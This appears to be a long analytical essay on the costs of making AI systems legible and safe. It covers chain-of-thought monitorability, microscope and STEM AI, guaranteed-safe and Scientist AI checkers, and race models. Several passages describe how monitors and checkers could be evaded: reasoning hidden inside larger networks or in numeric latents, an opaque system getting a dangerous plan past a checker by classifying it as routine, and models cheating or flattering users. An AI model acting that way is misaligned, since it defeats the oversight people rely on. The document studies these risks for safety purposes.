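Chess is a better test of whether a strong learner's concepts are beyond people. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to play without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched its network for concepts that human players use and found many strong correspondences, which had emerged during training. So an unconstrained learner can develop many human concepts by itself, at least in a game that people have studied for centuries. A legible version of the learner would not have to give up those concepts.

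AlphaZero also plays better than any person, so it presumably has some knowledge that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of that knowledge and teach it. They searched the network's internal representations for concepts that were both new to human chess and teachable, without specifying the concepts in advance. For each concept, they chose positions that illustrated it and used them as puzzles for four grandmasters.

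The grandmasters first attempted puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total. All four scored higher on the final puzzles than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

The individual gains are very uncertain because there were so few puzzles. If the researchers divided the puzzles equally among the three phases, each test had 12 to 16 of them, so a gain of six points would be one more correct answer out of 16, and the gain of 42 points would be five more out of 12. Some of the improvement could also come from practice with this kind of puzzle. To separate practice from learning, the researchers would need a second group of grandmasters who did the same puzzles but studied unrelated solutions in between.

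Even so, the study is evidence against the claim that people can learn none of a machine's concepts. It is much weaker evidence about how many they can learn. Schut and colleagues selected concepts for being teachable, so their success rate does not apply to the rest of what AlphaZero knows, and they describe a case in which the teaching failed. The students were also among the best players in the world. A grid operator's engineers may be just as expert in their own field, but someone would have to check whether they are.

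People can also use a concept without being able to interpret it. A grandmaster may learn from examples to play the right move without being able to explain what the positions have in common, and that would be enough to win games. But an engineer inspecting a world model needs to know what an entry means well enough to notice when it is wrong. An assessor could test for this knowledge by showing experts new cases and asking them to predict both the entry's value and the decision that follows from it.

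### The monitorability tax

With reasoning models, a developer has compared readability with ability directly. A person or another model can read the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Unlike a legible world model, this text may leave out much of what the network computed. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores it on two qualities: legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A grid planner that displayed line temperatures but computed its plans from something else would score well on legibility and badly on coverage. A language model did the scoring, and it gave high ratings to the chains of thought that several frontier models of the time wrote on difficult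 benchmarks.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) estimates what a developer gives up to keep the reasoning readable. It defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model relied on a hint or cheated on a task. OpenAI built 13 evaluations spanning 24 test environments. The score, G-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest answers scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

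A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so more of its reasoning can take place inside the network, hidden from the monitor. OpenAI therefore expected larger models to be harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal ability. To test this, it trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and gave each the same further training in mathematics, science and coding. It then ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, so that a small model using high effort could match the ability of a larger one using low effort. OpenAI measured ability by the average score on graduate-level science questions, a mathematics competition and programming problems.

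A developer that would otherwise run a large model at low effort could generally run a smaller one at higher effort and get answers of similar quality with reasoning that is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls what the developer gives up by switching the "monitorability tax", but uses the term for two different quantities. The table illustrates the difference with invented figures.

| Model | Reasoning | Inference compute per answer | Answers correct | Monitorability score |
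|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Brief | 1 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Large | Long | 4 | 78% | 0.55 |
| Small | Medium | 2 | 70% | 0.60 |
| Small | Long | 4 | 76% | 0.70 |

A developer now using the large model with brief reasoning could switch to the small model with medium reasoning without losing accuracy, but would use twice the compute, so the tax is an inference overhead of 100%. A developer already prepared to use four units of compute would lose two points of accuracy by choosing the small model over the large one, so the tax is a loss of performance. An assessor should report whichever tax matches the developer's real alternative. Adding the two would count the same tradeoff twice.

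OpenAI describes the loss of ability as small and the gain in monitorability as much larger. Its summary plots both but gives no figures for either, so the result is stronger evidence for the direction of these changes than for their size. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results were noticeably different from the others, perhaps by chance. The ability tests covered the same subjects as the training, and the tradeoff may be worse on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI also left out how long users wait, and a long wait could rule out the small model for urgent work.

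The average score can hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI found its models very monitorable overall, but monitorability was very low on one test of whether a model's reasoning reveals a tendency to please the user. The average is therefore a poor guide for a buyer whose main worry is flattery.

Developers can limit the extra compute by asking a model for more explanation only when someone wants to check an answer. OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions after they had answered, and monitors generally did better when they could read the resulting reasoning, which revealed more than the models' replies did. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

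The tax may not stay small. OpenAI studied two of its large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and found no serious decline in monitorability. But it warned that much larger runs might cause one. It has since added monitorability results to the system cards, or safety reports, for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI has also released test data and code so that other developers can report comparable figures.

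A change in design could have a bigger effect than further training. Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this limits what people can see even if nothing in the training discourages readable reasoning, though hybrid designs might keep part of the reasoning visible. If such models became clearly more capable, they would be the new unconstrained baseline. A developer who insisted on reasoning in words would then lose the whole difference in performance, and could no longer avoid most of that loss by choosing a smaller model of the same kind.

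### Finding the loss in the cases where the systems disagree

Once a developer has a small legible model and a baseline for the same job, an assessor can look for the performance loss directly. The most informative cases are those where the two systems disagree. If both are right or both are wrong, the case adds nothing to the difference between their scores. Suppose that they answer n questions, that only the baseline is right on b of them, and that only the legible model is right on c. The loss in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

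$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

With 2,000 questions, b = 110 and c = 70, the loss is 2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.3. People need to study only the 180 questions that exactly one model got right, instead of all 2,000. The separate counts also show failures that cancel out in the total. If b and c were both 90, the loss would be zero, but the legible model would still have failed on 90 questions that the baseline got right, and those might be the most important ones.

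For a planner, the assessor would count money instead of correct answers. Suppose the developer simulates ten years of mornings on the grid. On the mornings when the opaque planner does better, the readable one wastes an extra £52 million of electricity. On the other mornings, it wastes £12 million less than the opaque one. The net loss is £40 million, or the £4 million a year given earlier. The assessor needs to explain the £52 million, and can do so in five steps.

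1. Check that the baseline's advantage is real. Rudin describes a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the equipment and had nothing to do with the patient's body. A baseline that wins by such a shortcut may lose its advantage when the equipment changes, so the assessor should repeat the test on data from another site or simulator.
2. Train the legible model for longer. Any failures that disappear belong in its compute multiplier, since the developer can remove them by spending more on training.
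3. Give the model more time for each decision. If its plan then becomes as good as the baseline's, what it lacked was speed.
4. Make its existing entries finer, for instance by recording temperatures to a tenth of a degree instead of five degrees, or by dividing the weather map into smaller squares. Failures that this repairs come from missing precision.
5. Add an unnamed channel and train the model again. Failures that only this repairs probably come from a missing concept.

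The order of the changes matters because more than one of them may fix the same failure. An unnamed channel can carry a more exact temperature as easily as it can carry a new concept, so an assessor who tried the channel first would blame missing concepts for losses that finer entries could have prevented. A few failures will need two changes at once, and some will remain after all the changes have been made.

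The table continues the example, supposing that the baseline's advantage was real and that longer training removed none of the loss.

| Cause | Loss over ten years | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing speed | £9 million | Start earlier, simplify the forecast, or use the planner only where there is time |
| Missing precision | £17 million | Add finer entries, and pay people to check them |
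| Missing concepts | £21 million | Find the concept and teach it to the engineers, or accept the loss |
| Unexplained | £5 million | Look for combinations of causes |

The loss from slower decisions depends heavily on the job, and an operator who needs only a few large decisions a week may be able to ignore it. Developers can pay for more precision by adding entries, until there are more than anyone can check. The dispute between Rudin and Christiano and colleagues applies to the missing concepts, which the assessor can investigate further with something like the chess experiment. Engineers would study the mornings when the unnamed channel affected the plan most and try to predict its effect on new mornings. If they discover that it tracks wind direction, the developer can add wind direction as a named entry, remove the channel, and measure the loss again. The loss that remains after several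 such attempts is the best available estimate of the performance lost to legibility, though a better teacher might reduce it.

The procedure works only if the assessor can find out which system was right. On the grid, meter readings will show this within a week. In the SmartVault, the most important cases are those in which the footage would fool people. If people judge these cases, they will tend to favor the model that shares their concepts and mark the baseline wrong when it is right for reasons they can't follow, so the measured loss will be too small. Wherever possible, the assessor should use later events or independent instruments to settle disagreements, and should report separately any cases that remain unsettled.

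## Competitiveness in restricted, high-stakes roles

A developer who would never pay a hundred times the usual price for every answer might pay it for one in ten thousand. The total cost of a legible model therefore depends on how much people use it as well as on its compute multiplier. Safety researchers have proposed limited roles for constrained designs, including advising on a few large decisions, working in a single field, and checking other systems' output.

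### The cost of filling one role

Suppose one job takes a share s of all the compute that an operator spends on running AI, and a legible model that costs k times as much to run takes over that job. The other work still costs 1 − s of the old total, and the job now costs sk. As a share of the old total, the added cost is

$$(1-s) + sk - 1 = s(k-1)$$

If the job takes 1% of the compute, the operator pays 9% more when k is 10 and 99% more when k is 100.

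| Share of compute the role takes | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 10% | 100% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% | 999% |
| 10% | 90% | 990% | 9,990% |

Gao and colleagues estimated k at 100 to 1,000 for sparse models. To keep the added compute below 10%, an operator would have to limit such a model to 0.1% of its total compute if k is 100, or 0.01% if k is 1,000.

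The formula leaves out the cost of training, which is the same however rarely the model is used. Suppose a legible model costs £10 million more to train than an opaque one. If it advises on 20 investments, the extra training adds £500,000 to each. That is 0.125% of the price of a £400 million power line, but far more than most repairs cost. Running costs are low in a role with few decisions, but those decisions have to involve enough money to justify the extra training cost.

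### Microscope AI

Hubinger's microscope AI would fill such a role. Developers train a model to predict a body of data, then examine its internals with transparency tools to check that it only makes predictions, rather than searching for ways to achieve a goal, and to work out what it has learned. People then use that knowledge to make decisions. Hubinger quotes Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, who compares visualising a network to looking through a telescope, which teaches an astronomer a little about the telescope but much more about the stars.

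Hubinger thinks developers could probably train strong predictors competitively, given the success of GPT-2. He is less sure how much work it would take to extract their knowledge. Naming every feature of a large model could take more than a million hours, but an adviser on one decision needs only the features that bear on it. Naming 2,000 features at five minutes each would take about 170 hours, though someone would first have to find them. The study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero is a small example of the method. But its researchers could pick teachable concepts, and a company planning a power line would have to work with whatever concepts its decision depends on.

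Hubinger calls performance perhaps the biggest uncertainty about microscope AI. He thinks it could compete if people mainly want advanced AI for high-level decisions, such as those of a chief executive or an AI researcher. Keeping a person involved would be only a small disadvantage in such work, and customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker because people are easier to negotiate with. His example of AI research is doubtful, though, because researchers also make thousands of small choices about code and experiments, and Hubinger himself says that microscope AI would not help with large numbers of small decisions. For such tasks, he suggests that people might learn enough from the model to build other systems that could do them safely.

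The safety condition may also limit what people can ask. Hubinger points out that a world model that can identify someone's best action must in effect search for it, which is a kind of optimisation. Developers could rule out questions that require this, but then a grid operator couldn't ask how a power station's owner will respond to a change in prices.

### STEM AI

STEM AI would do the work itself, but only in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train it on abstract problems in those fields and use transparency tools to check that it does not reason about anything else. Hubinger proposes this limit because he thinks a system without a detailed model of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people.

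STEM AI could still be very valuable despite its restriction. Hubinger suggests that using it for protein folding or nanotechnology alone might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and that it might help cure major diseases. Whether developers could train it competitively depends on how hard these subjects are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. Its performance should be compared with that of the best system for scientific work, whatever data that system was trained on. If a general model gets better at science by also reading human conversation and argument, STEM AI would perform worse than that model even within its own field.

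Hubinger warns that STEM AI cannot help with alignment, because its safety depends on never thinking about humans and alignment requires thinking about them. He says no other proposal on his list has this limitation. A successful STEM AI could therefore increase the danger if its inventions made powerful AI easier to build without making it easier to align. Developers might direct it towards technologies that could help, such as whole-brain emulation (reproducing a human brain in software), but Hubinger is unsure whether that would work.

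Hubinger's warning may be slightly too broad, since some safety work is pure mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes training a system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a program that checks proofs. Such a system could help prove that other software is safe, but it could not decide what "safe" should mean for the people the software affects, so the warning still applies to that part of the work.

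### The cost of a checker

A legible model can also leave the work to an ordinary system and check the results. Suppose it checks a fraction r of N outputs, and each check costs c times as much as producing one output. The added cost is

$$\frac{rN \times c}{N} = rc$$

If checking an output costs twice as much as producing it, checking 5% of outputs adds 10% to the cost of production, and checking all of them adds 200%, which few operators would pay. If each check costs a tenth as much as producing the output, checking every output adds 10%.

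The value of c includes the legible model's multiplier, k, so if an opaque checker uses c₀ compute per check, a legible one uses kc₀. If the opaque grid planner simulates 5,000 candidate plans and picks the best, and an opaque checker only has to simulate the winner again, c₀ is 1/5,000 of the planner's compute. With a k of 100, c is 0.02, so the operator could have a legible model check every plan with 2% more compute.

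A checker may need less ability than the planner it checks, so training it may also take less than k times the planner's training compute. If an ordinary checker needs a hundredth of the planner's training compute, a legible checker with a k of 100 needs as much as the planner, which doubles the total compared with training the planner alone. With a k of 1,000, the legible checker needs ten times as much as the planner.

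### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose letting a system act only when a checker can give a quantitative guarantee about the result. In their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, a world model predicts the effects of the system's output, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the output meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the chance that it does not. For the grid, the world model would describe how switching, load and weather affect each line. The specification might require that no line overload more than once in ten years.

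The system that produces the plans can be completely opaque. People mainly need to be able to read and trust the world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues think may be simpler than the system that acts in it. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. If a model of the grid is also simpler than its planner, using a legible world model as a checker could hurt competitiveness far less than making the planner legible.

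Dalrymple and colleagues give two more reasons to expect low costs. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. Developers could also reuse specifications and proof methods for later systems, whereas they would probably have to pay for a full set of safety tests each time. This suggests a small c and a one-off cost that developers can spread over many systems, but Dalrymple and colleagues don't estimate either.

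One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the chance of failure at each step (ε) is 0.1%, the chance of no failure is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000, so such guarantees are most useful over short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, it would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That reply is weaker, because people might not be able to read the AI's own model.

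People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest describing a range of things each person might do and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. This keeps the model readable but makes the system more cautious. For example, a self-driving car that had to be safe whatever nearby drivers did might never join a motorway.

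Writing the specification is often harder than checking it, because no one has a precise definition of "harm". Restricting the AI's role makes the specification much easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues list easier targets, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or a computer that provably admits nobody without the right credentials. A specification for general advice to the public is much harder to write, because whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and how.

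### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

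The programme has since changed direction. Its current director, Nora Ammann, explains in the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that frontier AI progressed faster than expected. ARIA therefore moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

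ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available. This shows that a gatekeeper offers limited protection if people can get equally powerful AI without one, but not that gatekeepers are too expensive or technically unworkable.

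There is little evidence on costs. Ammann expects the benefits in areas such as grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials to reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but gives no running costs for a checker. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun working with industrial partners. ARIA has not yet reported any savings or overheads from that project.

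An older American programme, HACMS, shows that verified software can work in demanding conditions. Its verified components, including the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. But Ammann notes that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. The newer programme is betting that AI can do most of this work. An AI system would search for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence guarantees some property, and a small trusted program would check it. For a neural network that controls a power grid, the certificate might show that the grid always returns to a stable state.

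The move to cybersecurity changes which part of the cost formula has to be small. AI agents now write so much code that a checker would have to handle an enormous number of outputs. Checking all of them is practical only if c is tiny, as it may well be for a mechanical proof check. ARIA was still taking applications in autumn 2026, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, so results from this phase will take time.

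### Scientist AI

Mathematical proof is unlikely to settle whether an AI agent's email will mislead its reader or whether an experiment is too dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checker that estimates probabilities instead. One part of this "Scientist AI", the world model, generates theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. The system has no goals of its own. People could use it for scientific research, to help build later AI systems safely, or as a guardrail that blocks another system's action if the predicted risk is too high.

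Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, specify the guardrail more exactly. The predictor estimates the probability of a chosen harm if the system releases an answer, p₁, and if it withholds the answer, p₀. The guardrail then calculates the increase in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

If Δ reaches a threshold α, the guardrail withholds the answer. Suppose α is 0.5. An answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.3% has a Δ of 1.1, so the guardrail blocks it. One that raises the risk from 10% to 12% has a Δ of 0.2, so the guardrail releases it, although it adds ten times as much risk in absolute terms. An operator in a high-risk setting would need a lower threshold, which would block more answers.

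Each check needs at least two forecasts. The predictor can make each forecast directly or average over several sampled explanations, which is slower but should be more reliable. Suppose an agent uses 10,000 units of compute to produce a plan and one direct forecast takes 100. With two direct forecasts, c is 2%. If the predictor averages each forecast over 20 explanations at 100 units each, c rises to 40%. Bengio and his co-authors claimed in 2025 that a Scientist AI would become safer and more accurate with more compute. If so, an operator who saves money by giving the checker less compute also gives up some safety.

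*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit where Yoshua Bengio leads this work, goes further and claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. It argues that honest prediction makes the predictor both more accurate and less likely to deceive. Even if this is right, it does not show that the predictor is as cheap as an ordinary model, or that an agent with a guardrail gets as much done as one without. The formal argument also depends on assumptions that LawZero has proposed experiments to test.

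Bengio and colleagues answer several objections in the 2026 paper. One is that calculating the probabilities exactly is intractable. They therefore recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when the predictor is uncertain, which makes the system less useful. Another objection is that the predictor's answers might leave out some of its knowledge, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They reply that the predictor has to express its reasoning as statements in ordinary language and that training penalises inconsistent ones. They admit that this does not fully solve the problem, since the network might encode beliefs that it cannot put into words. However, they argue that a dangerous predictor would still need to make many coordinated errors, which training does not encourage.

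The guardrail also depends on withholding an answer being safe. On the power grid, doing nothing after a line fails may cause a blackout. Bengio and colleagues accept that an agent needs a cautious default action in such cases. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup system, since nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. The cost of the design should include this backup.

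Other papers would add further safeguards. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a checker that estimates a range of probabilities and uses the upper end to decide whether to deploy an answer, withhold it or defer the decision. If the checker defers 2% of a million decisions a year to people at £30 each, the operator pays an extra £600,000 a year. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

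Nobody can yet reliably estimate c for Scientist AI. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for preparing the training data but no finished method, and the papers on LawZero's research page include no demonstration with measured costs.

### When a restricted role is affordable

High stakes matter because a check is worth running only if it prevents more damage than it costs. A check saves pdD on average, where p is the probability that an output is harmful, d is the probability that the checker catches a harmful output, and D is the damage that output would do. Suppose one grid plan in 10,000 would cause a £50 million blackout and the checker catches 90% of such plans. Each check then saves £4,500 on average. With the same probabilities, checking a customer-service answer that could do £20 of damage saves less than a fifth of a penny.

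When a role involves few decisions, s or r stays small. But an operator who lowers r by checking 5% of outputs at random will miss at least 95% of the harmful ones. Checking every output whose failure would be serious, and leaving the rest unchecked, is better. Someone then has to decide which outputs are serious. If an opaque system makes that decision, it could get a dangerous plan past the checker by classifying it as routine.

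The job must also allow time for the check, though the operator can sometimes run it in advance. If the grid has 3,000 lines and each check takes ten minutes, checking a prepared response to each line's failure would take 500 hours on one machine, or one night on about 63. Preparing for every pair of failures would take about 4.5 million checks, so the operator would have to choose the most likely pairs.

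Finally, checking a plan has to be easier than producing one, and whether it is depends on what the checker has to confirm. Anyone who knows the rules can check that a chess move is legal, but only a very strong player can check that it is the best one. Similarly, a checker that only has to confirm that a plan keeps every line within its limits can be much weaker than the planner, but one that has to confirm that no better plan exists needs to be about as good as the planner.

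### How a restricted role fails

A system's role can grow if it performs well. Operators who find that a legible model gives good advice on large investments will want its advice on smaller ones. If its share of compute rises from 1% to 5% with a k of 10, the added cost rises from 9% to 45%. The safety argument may also fail. A STEM AI that helps design a drug might be useful for predicting how patients and regulators will respond to it, but training it on human behaviour would remove the reason for thinking it safe. Ammann's programme is meant to extend its methods from decision support to automated control, so the people who run it will have to recalculate both cost and safety as the role expands.

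A checker can also fall behind the system it checks. If the opaque planner begins to use concepts that the legible model lacks, the checker can approve plans it does not understand, which gives no protection, or reject them, which wastes good plans. Suppose the operator checks every plan and has the planner try again after each rejection. If the checker rejects a fraction q of plans, and rejections are independent, the cost of each accepted plan rises from 1 to

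$$\frac{1+c}{1-q}$$

If c is 0.1 and q is 20%, this is 1.375, so the added cost is 37.5% instead of 10%. Repeated attempts also give the planner more chances to produce a harmful plan that the checker wrongly accepts. The operator should therefore track the rejection rate after every upgrade to the planner, and have people check whether a sample of the rejected plans was rightly rejected.

Rivals may also drop the check. Doing so saves rc and lets a company act sooner, while other people may bear most of the damage from a rare failure. A grid operator with a regional monopoly can keep its checker without losing customers to a faster competitor, but a trading firm or an AI company may not be able to.

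## How large a tax can survive competition

Researchers who agree on the size of an alignment tax may still disagree about whether developers can bear it, because they expect different kinds of competition. Some require almost no overhead. Others require only that the tax be smaller than a developer's lead over its rivals, that the system be able to do one important job, or that rivals face the tax too.

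### An overhead that stays small

Christiano sets the strictest standard. He compares each proposal with the possibly unsafe system that developers could build with similar techniques. The further a safe system falls short of that one, he argues, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on safe systems and accept the risk. In *My research methodology* (2021), he applies his worst-case test to competitiveness as well as safety, so one plausible story in which a method is uncompetitive is enough to rule it out. In one of his stories, a model predicts events no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. These predictions are valuable and have no close substitute, so a developer who refuses to use the model out of distrust cannot compete.

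Christiano accepts some overhead. He expects that researchers may be able to show only that a safe method costs more by some limited factor, and adds that "it really matters whether it's 1.01 or 101 as expensive". Researchers would then have to measure the factor and how it changes with scale, since a factor of 1.01 in a pilot experiment could be much larger at full size.

The argument for such a strict standard is that a developer can use up a lead only once, while an overhead puts pressure on every developer for as long as it lasts, including those who care least about safety. Even a company in last place might adopt a method that costs 1% more. But such a method may not exist. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that passes his test at 25–50%. He also expects developers to accept some delay. In 2022, he guessed that concern about risk would slow them by three to six months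 if the danger looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his median bad scenario. His standard is therefore better read as a research target than as a forecast of what developers will refuse to accept.

### A tax smaller than the lead

Hubinger's test is more lenient. A design passes if the tax, in months, is less than the lead. But the effect of a tax over several years depends on how the tax arises.

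A developer might take a one-off delay, stopping all its research for four months to build inspection tools and then continuing at its old speed. A design with a constant four-month lag instead reaches each level of ability four months later than the unconstrained baseline. Repeated pauses add up, so three four-month pauses set a developer back a year. A developer that releases three models with a constant four-month lag is still only four months behind after the third.

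A design that improves more slowly than the baseline is worse than either. If it makes r months of ordinary progress in each month, its lag grows by 1 − r months every month, and the lead lasts for

$$\frac{l-t}{1-r}\ \text{months}$$

The table shows how many months of lead remain for a developer that starts nine months ahead, assuming its rival keeps pace with the unconstrained baseline. A negative number means the rival has overtaken the developer.

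| Tax | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One four-month pause | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A four-month pause now and every year | 5 | 1 | −3 | −7 |
| A constant four-month lag | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A four-month lag, then progress at 80% of the normal pace | 5 | 2.6 | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| A four-month lag, then progress at 60% of the normal pace | 5 | 0.2 | −4.6 | −9.4 |

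The last row resembles the earlier case of a legible design that gains from more compute but not from better algorithms. Such a design would pass Hubinger's test today but fail it in just over a year.

When a lead comes from having more effective compute than a rival, the comparison becomes simpler. Suppose the leader has R times as much. Its lead in years is ln R / ln g, and the lag of a constrained design is ln k / ln g, where g is the yearly growth of effective compute. The growth rate cancels out, so the design passes if

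$$k < R$$

A developer with four times its rival's effective compute can therefore stay ahead of that rival with a k of three but not a k of five, no matter how fast the field is moving.

The main weakness of this standard is that most developers have no lead. If only the leader can bear the tax, everyone else will still build unsafe systems, because they still face the pressure Christiano describes. The leader would have to use its lead time to reduce the tax for others, or use its own system to make the others less dangerous.

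### Enough ability for one task

Some researchers would accept a system that is worse than its rivals at nearly everything, as long as it can do one task that protects the world from those rivals. Yudkowsky calls such a task a "pivotal act". On this view, the system has to reach a threshold of ability, and its performance above that threshold doesn't matter.

Kokotajlo's example is iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to train AI systems to imitate people, then build more capable systems from the results. He considers it fairly quick to develop but weaker and more expensive than its competitors. He thinks neither drawback matters much in the scenario where one project's AI suddenly starts improving very rapidly. The system is already capable enough to start improving rapidly, and the first project to get that far could attract enough investment to cover the extra cost, perhaps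 because a government would take it over.

A large performance tax is therefore acceptable under this standard, but a long delay usually isn't. The deadline depends on the task. If the task is to gain a decisive advantage, the safe system has to reach the threshold before any rival does. If the task is to protect people from dangerous systems, for example by repairing flaws in the software that runs power stations, the deadline is when somebody could do serious damage. Suppose a rival will reach the necessary level of ability in nine months but would need another six to turn it into a dangerous weapon. The flaws must then be repaired within 15 months, so the safe system has to be ready early enough to leave time for the repairs.

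The case for this standard is weak until someone names the task. A legible model might check software very well and still be unable to make anyone install the repairs. A task that would permanently stop every other developer probably requires much more ability, and also gives a great deal of power to whoever controls the system. How well a design competes also depends on the job. Kokotajlo thinks a system designed to avoid large impacts could compete well in an ordinary economy but would be a poor adviser to a world leader, whose decisions have to have an impact.

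### A tax that rivals must pay too

An agreement or law can let developers accept a much larger tax, because the lead that matters is then the one over the nearest rival that isn't bound by it. If every developer has to accept the same six-month delay, their order doesn't change. If a law binds American companies but not Chinese ones, an American company needs to consider only its lead over Chinese companies.

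Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for legislation of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks a pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants the law to slow progress at the frontier. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he thinks only a law can make all companies comply. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also want industry-wide safety rules, because a careful company would otherwise lose to competitors who ignore the risks. They don't explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

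Voluntary agreements are particularly vulnerable to this problem. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, arguing that one rival never will, so Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge. A law avoids this only for the companies it covers. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks the United States must keep its lead over China, and that Amodei accepts that this lead limits how far democracies can slow down alone. *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

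The objection about China assumes that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) argues that they would slow down too, because much of their progress comes from following closely behind. Chinese companies train on the answers of American models (distillation), and they can buy specialised training data cheaply a few months after American companies have paid full price for it. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

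Limits on computing power would set the leader back further. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a developer that gives up half its compute falls behind by ln 2 / ln 15 of a year, or about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. The argument works best for short delays, because a follower can still advance through its own research after the leader stops, though more slowly.

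### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is small, cutting corners on safety helps a team more than capability does.

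A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. The result depends on what the teams know:

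- If no team knows any capability, including its own, they all choose s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)).
- If every capability is public, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its advantage in capability over the second team.

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1.

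| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every capability is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
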